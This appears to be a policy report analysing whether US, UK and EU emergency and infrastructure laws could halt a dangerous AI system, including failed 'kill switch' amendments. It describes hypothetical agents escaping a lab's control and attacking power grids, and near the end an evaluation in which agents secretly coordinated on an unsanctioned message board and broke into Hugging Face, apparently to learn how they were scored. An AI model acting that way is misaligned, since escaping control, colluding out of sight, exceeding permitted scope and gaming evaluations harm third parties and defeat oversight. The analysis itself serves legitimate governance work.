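The wording on devices at first looks more promising. Under the U.S. Code, a device must be able to emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilocycles and 100,000 megacycles and be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Computers meet the first condition because their circuits emit faint radio noise in that range. Chatbots can plan routes, and Bullock and colleagues think the definition could arguably cover most of the computers and data centres used for AI, on the theory that the systems they run can aid navigation.

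This reading is clever, but a court would very likely reject it. Congress adopted the wording in 1951 to deal with facilities that might help an enemy navigate, such as a transmitter that bombers could follow to a city. An aircraft five miles away could not navigate by a server's radio noise.

The president can also suspend or amend the Federal Communications Commission's rules for any device that emits radiation, whether or not the device is useful for navigation. The commission already limits radio noise from computers, so he could try to rewrite those limits to exclude servers that run a dangerous model. But section 606(g) bars any amendment that the commission could not lawfully make itself, and the commission's authority over computer noise exists to prevent interference with radio signals, which is unrelated to AI safety.

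Section 606(d), which Congress added in January 1942, is a better match for a data centre's cables. It lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication". Jessica Rosenworcel of the Federal Communications Commission has warned about this power, as Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet* reports. *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, from Rep. Eshoo's office, supports a bill to limit the power and cites a 2010 Senate report that accepted that the president could use section 606 to "shut a network down". Closing the cables would end remote access to a model hosted there, although the model could keep running inside the building. However, the president can use this subsection only during a state or threat of war, a restriction that a U.S. Congress report on the wartime bill also described.

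At least one president seems to have invoked these powers, including section 606(c). The notes in the U.S. Code list an order on the use and control of radio stations, dated 10 December 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. President Truman revoked it in 1947. Frederick Joyce, a telecommunications lawyer, nonetheless writes in JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) that no president has invoked these powers, and Bullock and colleagues say the same of section 606(c). During the Cold War, officials kept section 606 in their plans for nuclear war, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

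Disuse makes a novel reading of a statute harder to defend, though it does not repeal the statute. A president who closed radio transmitters during a war would still be in a strong legal position. The Supreme Court counted it against the government that no president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in nearly half a century, even though presidents had regularly used the act for other purposes. A president who claimed a power over AI under section 606(c) would have to explain why nobody had identified such a power in the era of mainframes or the early internet.

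### An accident at an American laboratory

Suppose an American company trains a model in its own Nevada data centre and uses it only for internal research. The model's agents escape the company's control and begin damaging the computers of nearby power companies. No foreigner is involved, nobody intended an attack, and the data centre broadcasts nothing.

| Power | Trigger | What the president could do |
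|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | Met | Declare an emergency, which opens other powers |
| IEEPA | Not met, because the threat began at home | Nothing against the laboratory |
| Section 606(c) | Met | Close radio links, but not the servers |
| Section 606(d) | Not met without a threat of war | Nothing, although the cables are covered |

Government lawyers would look for a foreign connection. The chips probably came from Taiwan, some of the engineers are likely to be foreign, and a hostile state might try to steal the model in the confusion. None of these caused the accident, so they do not make its source substantially foreign. Judges are reluctant to second-guess a president during a crisis. One might let a weakly reasoned order stand for some days, but it would be reckless to rely on that.

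Section 606(c) passes the test only for equipment such as satellite dishes and mobile phone masts. Shutting these down could stop the agents from spreading over wireless links, which might help if someone else had already disconnected the cables. The declaration would also let the president call up military reservists, who could help restore power, but it would not let him order the company to turn off the model.

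If the agents copied themselves to servers abroad and continued the attack from there, the president could then argue that the threat had a substantial foreign source, even though it began in Nevada. IEEPA would let him forbid American companies to do business with the foreign hosts, and perhaps require American networks to block traffic from them. He would need some other power to act against the original model, which would still be running in Nevada.

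## Civil emergency powers in the UK and the EU

Part 2 of the UK's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets ministers make temporary regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do, including ordering a company to turn off its servers. If the Nevada accident happened at a data centre in Slough, ministers would not need to find a foreign connection to use these powers. The EU has no equivalent. Its emergency laws mostly help member states share supplies and coordinate, and they leave shutdowns to national governments.

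### What the British Act allows

The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK or one of its regions, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. A threat to human welfare must involve loss of life, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption of health services, transport, communications or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. If an AI system crashed hospital computers, the event would qualify whether or not anybody intended it. The event can also take place abroad.

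Ministers must then be satisfied that an emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur", that they need regulations to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it, and that the need is urgent. Each provision must also be "in due proportion" to the aspect of the emergency that it addresses. The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but the prime minister or another senior minister can make them alone if waiting might cause serious damage.

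Emergency regulations can have a very wide scope. They can prohibit any specified activity, confiscate or destroy property without compensation, suspend other Acts, and let an official give orders orally. To deal with a runaway AI system, ministers could order a cloud company to disconnect its machines and seize the building if the company refused. They could also suspend parts of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 so that government engineers could enter infected computers belonging to bystanders. The prohibited activity does not have to involve a sale or an export, so the regulations could cover a model that its developer uses only in-house.

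The limits on emergency regulations mostly concern punishment and duration. The regulations cannot ban strikes, conscript anyone, or amend the Human Rights Act or Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act. The only offences they can create are disobeying the regulations or an order made under them, and obstructing anyone who is carrying them out. The maximum prison sentence is three months, compared with ten years under British export law. The maximum fine is "level 5", which has been unlimited in England and Wales since 2015 but is £5,000 in Scotland.

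Emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if either House of Parliament fails to approve them within seven days of receiving them. Parliament must return from a recess to consider them, and the two Houses can amend them if both agree. Ministers may make the same regulations again when they expire, so they could extend a month's delay to a model's release. A permanent licensing scheme would be impractical because it would need a fresh vote every month. Courts can quash the regulations, as they can any other secondary legislation.

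### Why ministers have avoided it

Part 2 came into force more than 20 years ago, and no government appears to have used it. Governments used its predecessor, the Emergency Powers Act 1920, about a dozen times, mostly during strikes.

The pandemic plainly met the 2004 Act's definition of an emergency, but ministers relied on public health law and a new Coronavirus Act. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs in March 2020 that the government had known about the problem too early for it to qualify under the 2004 Act, and that regulations made under it might face a legal challenge. Critics such as Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, thought the Act applied and suspected that ministers preferred laws with weaker parliamentary control.

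Sumption's argument fits the text better, because the Act does not require an emergency to be a surprise. But Rees-Mogg's caution matters for AI, because governments have discussed catastrophic AI risk in public for years. A developer's lawyers would quote those discussions to show that ministers had plenty of time to ask Parliament for primary legislation. Parliament also passed the Coronavirus Act within a week and the steel legislation of 2025 in a day, which makes it harder to claim that only emergency regulations would be fast enough.

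Lack of practice is also a problem. Mason writes in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that the War Book of 1939, the government's plan for moving the country to war, would have been impossible without existing emergency powers and a series of earlier War Books going back to 1911. Officials who had to write regulations about model weights and cloud servers overnight, under a statute nobody had used, would probably make mistakes. They could reduce that danger by drafting the regulations now.

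### How likely and how near?

The Act would work well if AI agents were already spreading through British hospitals and power companies. The emergency would be under way and the need urgent, so a court would be very unlikely to object to an order disconnecting the affected machines. The order would still have to be proportionate. Disconnecting a whole data centre might stop the agents but also cut a hospital off from its patient records, so ministers would have to consider whether they could isolate only part of it.

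The Act is much harder to apply to a model that testers have merely judged dangerous. An event counts if it "may cause" deaths or disruption, with no minimum probability, but the emergency must at least be about to occur.

A government lawyer could try to meet the timing requirement by arguing that the emergency is the threatening situation rather than the damage. If anyone can use a model that can break into the power grid, a situation that threatens serious damage already exists, even if nobody is planning an attack. This reading follows the text closely, but it would also make an ageing dam or a badly run chemical plant an emergency for years, leaving only the urgency test to limit the Act to real crises. A judge would probably ask what had recently changed to justify using the Act now.

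| Facts | Is an emergency at least about to occur? | Would regulations probably survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are moving through hospital and power company networks | Yes, it is occurring | Yes |
| A known group has stolen a model's weights and is preparing an attack | Yes | Yes, if aimed at that group and the servers it uses |
| Tests show that a model can break into power grids, and the developer will publish the weights tomorrow | Arguable | Perhaps, for a short delay |
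| The tests show the same, but the developer keeps the model in-house and has set no release date | Doubtful | Probably not |

In the third case, ministers would also have to consider whether they could use existing powers instead. Under section 21, regulations that duplicate an existing power still count as necessary if, among other things, using that power would risk serious delay or might not be effective enough. The Export Control Act already lets ministers restrict publication of the weights immediately, so a court could ask why they also needed emergency regulations. Ministers could fairly answer that export law does not cover people who use the model inside Britain.

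Ministers would also need evidence. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, reports continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. This disagreement would not by itself prevent ministers from using the Act, because the Act requires the minister to be "satisfied", and a court would ask only whether a reasonable minister could have been. Test results for the particular model would be far more persuasive than general warnings about AI.

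### Developers and servers abroad

Most of the developers whose models might cause an emergency are foreign. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading open and closed models, and that these firms are outside the UK's jurisdiction. Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by an American company, Alphabet.

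The Act extends only to the UK. The UK Parliament expressly allowed regulations to cover the territorial sea, British fishing waters and the continental shelf, which suggests that it did not expect them to govern conduct in California. Ministers could reply that regulations can do anything an Act of Parliament can, and that Parliament can legislate for conduct abroad if it uses clear words. Even if they won that argument in a UK court, an American court would be unlikely to enforce the order.

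Ministers could instead give orders to people and companies in Britain. They could tell internet providers to block a model, forbid businesses to use it, or shut down the servers that run it. They might even order a developer's London staff to shut down servers abroad, if those staff still had the technical access to do so. Blocking would greatly reduce ordinary use, although people could get round it with a virtual private network. It would be much less effective against AI agents that attack British systems from foreign servers, because agents that can break into computers can also route their traffic through machines in other countries.

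### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposal

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks, argued that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". According to Nathan Gevao of the law firm Burges Salmon, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the centre considered the voluntary commitments Britain relies on "imperfect and fragile". It recommended a framework for anticipating, preventing, preparing for and responding to threats, modelled on the country's biological security strategy. AI companies would have to report serious incidents. In a crisis, the government could demand information from them, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. TIME suggested that the idea could catch on in other countries with limited jurisdiction.

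Taken literally, the centre's claim is too strong, because once an emergency is under way, ministers could use regulations under the 2004 Act to do all of these things to a company in Britain. The claim is much more convincing for the period before an emergency. Ministers need to know what a model can do to tell whether an emergency is about to occur, but they cannot use the Act's emergency powers to find out until they can show that one is coming. A standing duty to report incidents would give them this information without their having to show that first.

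Part 1 of the Act, which deals with planning for emergencies, might make some of this information available without new legislation. It lists public bodies and companies, such as electricity and telephone companies, and ministers can make regulations requiring one listed body to disclose information to another. Ministers can add to the list with the approval of both Houses. They could add the largest developers and the body responsible for the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, and then require the developers to give that body test results that bear on the risk of an emergency. Ministers can use Part 1 even when no emergency is close. However, its drafters had in mind organisations that respond to emergencies, not ones that might cause them, and the rule that courts read general powers narrowly would help a developer that objected.

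The centre's proposal would not by itself solve the problem of foreign developers. The government could direct these companies only to the extent that it had leverage over them, which in practice would come from their British offices and customers.

### Calls for an AI bill and the government's answer

On 14 September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) points out that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block releases that pose unacceptable risks, and that the AI Security Institute has no statutory power. The committee proposed a single AI regulator, a ban on some uses and prior approval for other high-risk systems. Its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concentrates on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get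 a remedy. Prior approval could also delay a catastrophically dangerous model, but only if the bill classed such models as high-risk.

The business committee's report followed on 18 November and deals more directly with catastrophic risk. It identifies ten gaps in British law, including a lack of powers to access models, require incident reports and restrict or halt deployment, as well as weak controls on training, internal use and the irreversible release of weights. The committee also asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together.

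The UK government has been cautious. In early September it declined to support a backbench bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but was exploring narrower national security measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Later that month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told the business committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

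The UK government's most concrete step has been an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tabled on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, is more alarmed by what seems to be the same clause, which she reads as letting ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world and impose sanctions on those that refuse. On her reading, a developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier simply because a British energy company or data centre used its model.

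Smith objects that Parliament had very little time to examine the clause, and that Britain depends on foreign models and could lose access to them. She cites research which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. This drawback is real, but using British customers as the connection to foreign developers is also sensible, since a company that wants to sell to British power stations has a reason to cooperate. The bill was still before Parliament at the end of November. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reported that peers had also sought a power to shut down data centres.

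On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs a recent letter in which the AI Security Institute told him that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

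A domestic AI bill would follow agreement on international principles. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, accepts that some safeguards may have to start sooner, and has no timetable for a bill. In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators.

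Britain could introduce a reporting duty or a carefully drafted emergency power for companies and servers in the country without the G20. Waiting for other countries makes some sense when most developers are abroad, but it is a poor reason to delay either measure. A recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions shows that the threat is not remote. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing. Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences, but announced no emergency regulations.

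### Articles 122 and 222 of the EU treaty

The EU's widest emergency power is Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). It lets the Council adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", in particular when there are severe difficulties in the supply of certain products. The Council acts on a proposal from the Commission and decides by qualified majority, and the European Parliament has no vote. The article's second paragraph allows financial help for a member state in severe difficulties because of a natural disaster or an exceptional event beyond its control.

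The Council has mostly used Article 122 to manage supplies and money. In 2020 it created a scheme of up to €100 billion in loans to protect jobs during the pandemic. In the summer of 2022 it took 16 days from the Commission's proposal to adopt a plan for cutting gas use by 15%, and it later capped the revenues of some electricity producers. But in December 2025 it used the article to forbid the return of frozen Russian central bank assets, on the grounds that returning them could cause economic harm.

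In principle, the Council could use Article 122 to suspend access to an AI model that had disabled payment systems across Europe. It would have to adopt a new regulation, because the article gives nobody a standing power to issue orders to companies. It would also need an economic reason. That would be harder to give for a model that had only failed a safety test, which would not yet have affected the economy, or for one that might help somebody make a pathogen, which is mainly a danger to life. Under the principle of conferral, the EU can act only within the powers its treaties give it, so presenting a public safety measure as economic policy would be risky. The Parliament has no vote on Article 122 measures and already resents this. In 2025 it sued the Council for using the article to set up a €150 billion defence loan scheme.

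Article 222, the solidarity clause, fits an AI accident better but does much less. It applies when a member state suffers a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster, so a disaster caused by runaway AI agents could trigger it even if no person had planned an attack. If the affected state asks for help, the EU must use the resources available to it, including military ones that member states provide. The clause also covers preventing terrorist threats but does not mention preventing accidents.

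Under the Council's 2014 rules for applying Article 222, a state should ask for help only when a crisis clearly overwhelms its own capacity, after it has tried the other means available. No state has invoked the article, and France chose the separate mutual defence clause after the Paris attacks of 2015. Under Article 222, Dutch engineers could help Estonia restore its power grid, but neither they nor the Commission would gain any authority over the AI developer.

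### The internal market emergency regulation

During the first weeks of the pandemic, EU countries closed borders and stopped masks from leaving for other member states. Regulation 2024/2747, the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, is meant to prevent a repeat. It has applied since 29 May 2026 and has two crisis modes, both of which the Council activates on a proposal from the Commission for up to six months at a time:

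- Vigilance mode is for a threat that could grow into an internal market emergency within six months. Its main tool is monitoring the supply of critical goods and services.
- Emergency mode is for a crisis that severely disrupts free movement or supply chains. The Commission can ask companies about their stocks and production capacity, ask them to give priority to orders for crisis-relevant goods or services, and buy goods on behalf of member states.

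A large AI-enabled attack could trigger emergency mode, since the crisis can be man-made and can begin outside the EU. But the trigger is damage to the market rather than the danger of a technology, so a model that nobody had yet misused would probably not qualify even for vigilance mode. The Commission can request information about supply, such as how many replacement servers a company has in stock, but it would struggle to use the same power to demand the results of a model's safety tests.

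A company can decline a priority request, unlike an American priority order, but if it accepts, it must fill the request ahead of its other business. The Commission could use such a request to get cloud capacity for a hospital after an attack, or a security company's help in repairing the hospital's systems. It could not use one to make a developer stop serving customers, because priority requests are always requests to supply something.

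The regulation also excludes medicines and other medical countermeasures, semiconductors, energy products, financial services and defence products, most of which have their own crisis rules. Because semiconductors are excluded, the regulation does not cover the AI hardware that might have been easiest to control. It also restricts member states' freedom to block goods and services during an emergency, because its purpose is to keep the market open. A country that banned a foreign AI service would have to show that the ban was justified, proportionate and not discriminatory.

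National governments sometimes block online services. In May 2024, during riots in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, the French government blocked TikTok there for two weeks. In April 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that the block was unlawful because the government had set no end date and had not first looked for a less drastic measure. But the court accepted that a government may interrupt a service in exceptional circumstances if the interruption is indispensable, no milder measure is immediately available, and the interruption lasts only as long as it takes to find one. A French order against an AI model would probably have to meet the same conditions, and it would have no effect in Germany.

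## Critical infrastructure powers

Unlike British emergency regulations, which lapse after 30 days, infrastructure law binds power companies, hospitals and water suppliers at all times. Legislators wrote most of it to keep essential services working. If an AI system attacks a power company, the company will usually have legal duties, such as reporting the attack, but whoever built or ran the system may have none. The US, the UK and the EU have few powers to stop a dangerous system at its source, and in 2026 legislators in London and Washington tried to create some.

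### Is AI a threat to infrastructure or a part of it?

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Federal policy sorts it into 16 sectors, including energy, water and information technology. In Britain, "critical national infrastructure" is mainly a policy label, and legal duties apply to services that are listed separately. The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 defines it as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system necessary for an essential service.

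People who want to apply critical infrastructure laws to AI make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that AI threatens infrastructure, for example because AI agents can break into a power grid. This gives officials a reason to act, but they still need legal authority over whoever runs the agents. The second is that AI developers or data centres are themselves infrastructure, which would put them under the same regulators as power stations.

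The second claim is fairly strong for data centres. In a February 2026 committee debate, a speaker recalled that a glitch at one Amazon data centre in the US had taken down online services worldwide (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024.

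Critical infrastructure designation is a poor basis for a shutdown power. Infrastructure regulators exist to prevent outages, so designating a data centre gives them a reason to keep it running. The designation may not cover AI models either. In 2013, President Obama ordered officials to list infrastructure where a cyberattack could be catastrophic, but barred them from including commercial IT products or consumer IT services. A hosted chatbot would probably have been one or the other.

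### What CISA can order

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the main US agency for protecting infrastructure from cyberattack. It can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies. In early 2024, it gave them about two days to disconnect certain remote-access products made by the software company Ivanti. CISA could order the same agencies to stop using a dangerous AI model.

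CISA has no comparable power over private companies, which it mostly advises. Congress has given it a narrow subpoena power to identify the owners of vulnerable internet-connected devices so that it can warn them. CISA could use this power to find the owner of a hospital server that AI agents were about to exploit, but not to make the agents' developer hand over test results or stop running the agents.

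The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) adds a reporting duty that begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. Covered companies in 16 sectors must then report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. If a company does not report, CISA can demand the information, then issue a subpoena, and finally ask the attorney general to enforce it in court. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for the final rule, and then aimed for May 2026.

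CIRCIA requires the organisation that experiences an incident to report it. An electricity company would report that intruders had entered its control systems, but it might not know that the intruders were AI agents or why they had attacked. The agents' developer would know far more because it holds their logs, but it would not have to report an attack on another organisation's systems.

### Orders to pipelines and power grids

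Some sector regulators can issue binding orders to private companies. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration ordered the most important pipeline operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours. It later ordered them to adopt specific defences. It could act quickly because its statute lets it issue emergency security directives without public consultation. These directives apply to transport and pipeline operators, so the agency could use them to make an operator disconnect an AI system but not to bind the system's developer.

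Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act goes further by letting the Energy Secretary order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity in an emergency, such as a shortage. The department has used this power repeatedly since May 2025 to keep a Michigan coal plant open past its planned closing date. During a winter storm in January 2026, it let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centres.

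These orders were meant to increase the supply of power. An order restricting deliveries to a data centre might be lawful during a shortage, and a 2025 Texas law requires that it be possible to cut off large new electricity users during a shortage. But if power were plentiful and the only problem were a dangerous model, the secretary would be using an energy law for a purpose unrelated to the power supply, and would very likely lose in court.

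Section 215A of the same act, which Congress added in 2015, is more promising. The president must first identify a "grid security emergency", which includes imminent danger of a malicious electronic act that could seriously disrupt the grid. The Energy Secretary can then order, without notice or a hearing, whatever emergency measures he or she judges necessary to protect or restore the grid's reliability. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it if the president finds that the emergency continues.

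In the Nevada accident discussed earlier, agents escape from an American laboratory and damage power companies' computers. IEEPA could not be used because the threat began in the United States. Section 215A has no such limit, and its orders can bind any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure. A large data centre that draws power directly from the transmission network could arguably count as a user. If it did, the secretary could order its operator to disconnect the servers running the agents, on the grounds that this was needed to protect the grid.

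The company's lawyers would have good grounds to deny that there was a "malicious act", since nobody at the laboratory intended an attack. They could also argue, with good reason, that "user" means a participant in the power system, such as an electricity trader, and not a customer whose software misbehaves. A judge might well side with the government anyway if substations were failing. But the government's argument works only for AI systems that threaten the grid, and no president appears to have declared a grid security emergency.

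### British network rules

The UK's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, as well as cloud services, search engines and online marketplaces. Covered organisations must take proportionate security measures and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Regulators can inspect them, order them to correct failings and fine them up to £17 million.

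Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* calls the bill, introduced in November 2025, the first major overhaul of British cybersecurity legislation in almost a decade. The bill amends the 2018 Network and Information Systems Regulations to cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and it requires an initial report of a serious incident within 24 hours. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) also lists changes to the rules on demanding information and imposing fines. Westminster Brief reports that the minister told the Lords on 14 July 2026 that the bill's first objective was to safeguard the services people rely on most.

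Under the bill as introduced, a data centre that serves the UK is within scope if it has at least one megawatt of computing capacity, or ten megawatts if a company uses it only for itself. An AI developer that trained a frontier model in its own British data centre would easily pass the ten-megawatt threshold. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* points out that the bill's new categories apply wherever the company is established, but that the bill is still narrower in scope than the equivalent EU directive.

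The UK's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* does not name AI models among the digital services it regulates. An amendment from Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones would have added "an AI product or service" after the reference to search engines. It was a probing amendment, which peers use to get an explanation from the minister. A hosted model could arguably count as a cloud service already, but developers would have good reason to dispute this.

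Ministers would also gain a power to give regulated organisations directions for national security. As introduced, the bill allows a direction when somebody has compromised, or might compromise, an organisation's network and information systems, and the direction is necessary and proportionate. The maximum fine for disobeying a direction is £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

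A minister could probably use this power to make a water company disconnect an AI agent that had taken over its pumps. It is less certain that a minister could make a data centre switch off a customer's agents that were attacking a water company elsewhere, because the data centre's own systems might be working perfectly. The government could argue that a data centre full of hostile agents is also at risk of compromise, which is plausible but depends on the facts.

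In written evidence to MPs in January 2026, PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns to pause frontier AI development, criticised the bill for basing its incident-reporting tests on effects, such as how many users an incident disrupts and for how long. A strange failure with small effects could therefore go unreported, and the same system could then fail elsewhere with much larger effects. PauseAI UK proposed requiring reports of new kinds of AI failure even where somebody had prevented the harm, and passing the details to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours.

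It also noted that nothing in the bill required operators to be able to disable an AI system, or to have a fallback if they did. The lack of a fallback matters because a hospital that cannot work without its AI system has a strong incentive to leave a compromised one running, and a regulator that cares about continuity may support doing so.

Ministers later accepted part of this criticism. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the government was considering how the bill could deal better with loss of control, including how companies could identify and report near misses. Officials were also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The amendment followed on 19 October, and the same set of changes limited the sharing of information abroad to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence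 alliance, according to Telecompaper.

Smith reads the October clause to mean that a developer could count as a critical supplier even if an energy company had only built on the developer's open-weight model. That would be one of the few legal powers over companies that publish their model weights. A minister could use it to ask the developer how the model behaves, but not to recall copies that others have downloaded.

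### The failed British shutdown amendments

In spring 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed an amendment that would have let the Secretary of State shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported it, including a former Conservative science minister, but the government did not endorse it. The amendment would have required data centre operators to install shutdown equipment and practise using it. Ministers would have had to give them as much notice as possible, and operators could have challenged the decision in the High Court. After a shutdown, operators could have reopened a data centre only after taking measures to reduce the risk and setting up monitoring.

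The amendment in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would have required reasonable grounds to believe that a relevant network or information system was compromised, and that an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" had caused or contributed to this, whether or not the AI had acted autonomously. It therefore targeted the source of an attack, and a minister would not have had to show malice.

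Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a campaign group that backed the amendment, said it would help if criminals used British data centres for cyberattacks or if somebody was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. The wording fits the first case much better, because a laboratory quietly training a dangerous model would not yet have compromised anybody's systems.

The Commons had not decided on the amendment by 3 June. MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026) reports that MPs completed their work on the bill in mid-June and sent it to the Lords. The bill evidently reached the Lords without Sobel's power, because Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a similar one. According to ITPro, he called it a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise infrastructure.

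*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring narrower powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. A week later the government had rejected the kill switch, arguing that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if they remained available elsewhere or were developed there by others, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

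This is a sound objection to blocking a foreign chatbot, because users can get round a block, but a weak one to switching off agents running on servers in Slough, which stop when those servers stop, whatever happens in California. Some copies may survive elsewhere, but that is also true of most malware, and operators still disconnect infected servers. A better argument for ministers would have been that the Civil Contingencies Act already lets them order a shutdown once an emergency is under way. The amendment would still have added the equipment and the rehearsals, without which an order might take far too long to carry out.

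Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that a kill switch was a necessary safeguard but solved only half the problem, because reliance on foreign technology companies lets foreign powers shut down British infrastructure. The June export order, which cut off the AI Security Institute, supports his point.

The bill was not yet law on 24 November 2026, when MPs were still considering the Lords' amendments. They voted 278 to 93 that day against a Conservative-backed change to one of them, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026). Bills at this stage usually become law soon afterwards. The published accounts of the government's October clause describe inspection, testing and penalties, but no power to shut down a data centre.

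### The EU directives

The EU's second Network and Information Security Directive (NIS2) covers most medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors. These include energy, health, cloud computing and data centre services, but there is no category for AI developers. Member states had to pass their own laws to put the directive into effect by October 2024, and most missed the deadline.

NIS2 requires organisations to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and usually a final report within a month after that. They report to a national authority or to the country's computer security incident response team. Reporting near misses is voluntary. Authorities can carry out inspections and security audits, give binding instructions and order organisations to stop conduct that breaks the directive. For the most important organisations,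 which NIS2 calls essential entities, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

If other measures have failed, authorities can also have an essential entity's certification or authorisation suspended until it corrects the problem, and ask for its chief executive to be temporarily banned from managing it. Suspension can shut down a service only if the service needs an authorisation, and a company does not generally need one to run an AI model.

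A national authority could have more success by acting on the AI supplier's customers. NIS2 requires companies to manage risks from their suppliers, so the authority could instruct a power company to stop using an AI system that was putting its network at risk, though the system would still be available to everyone else.

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers all hazards, including accidents and sabotage. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify which organisations in 11 sectors it applies to. Those organisations must assess their risks, take measures to keep their services running and report serious disruptions within 24 hours. Data centres and cloud providers are exempt from most of these duties because NIS2 already regulates them. Neither directive gives anyone authority over an AI system just because it is dangerous.

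### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

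The case shows how infrastructure law treats an attack that no person planned. The next table leaves out emergency powers and AI legislation such as the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents.

| Jurisdiction | Who would have to report | To whom, and how soon | Who could order OpenAI to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Hugging Face, if CIRCIA's final rule was in force and covered it | CISA, within 72 hours | Nobody |
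| UK | Hugging Face, if it counts as a cloud provider and its UK service suffered substantially | The Information Commissioner, within 72 hours | Nobody |
| EU | Hugging Face, if national law under NIS2 covers it | A national authority or response team, with a warning within 24 hours | A national authority, but only if OpenAI was covered and had broken its own security duties |

The US, UK and EU systems all rely first on the victim to report an incident. Hugging Face could report what the intruders had done to its servers, but it could not know what hundreds of agents had written to each other on a message board inside someone else's evaluation, information that OpenAI held.

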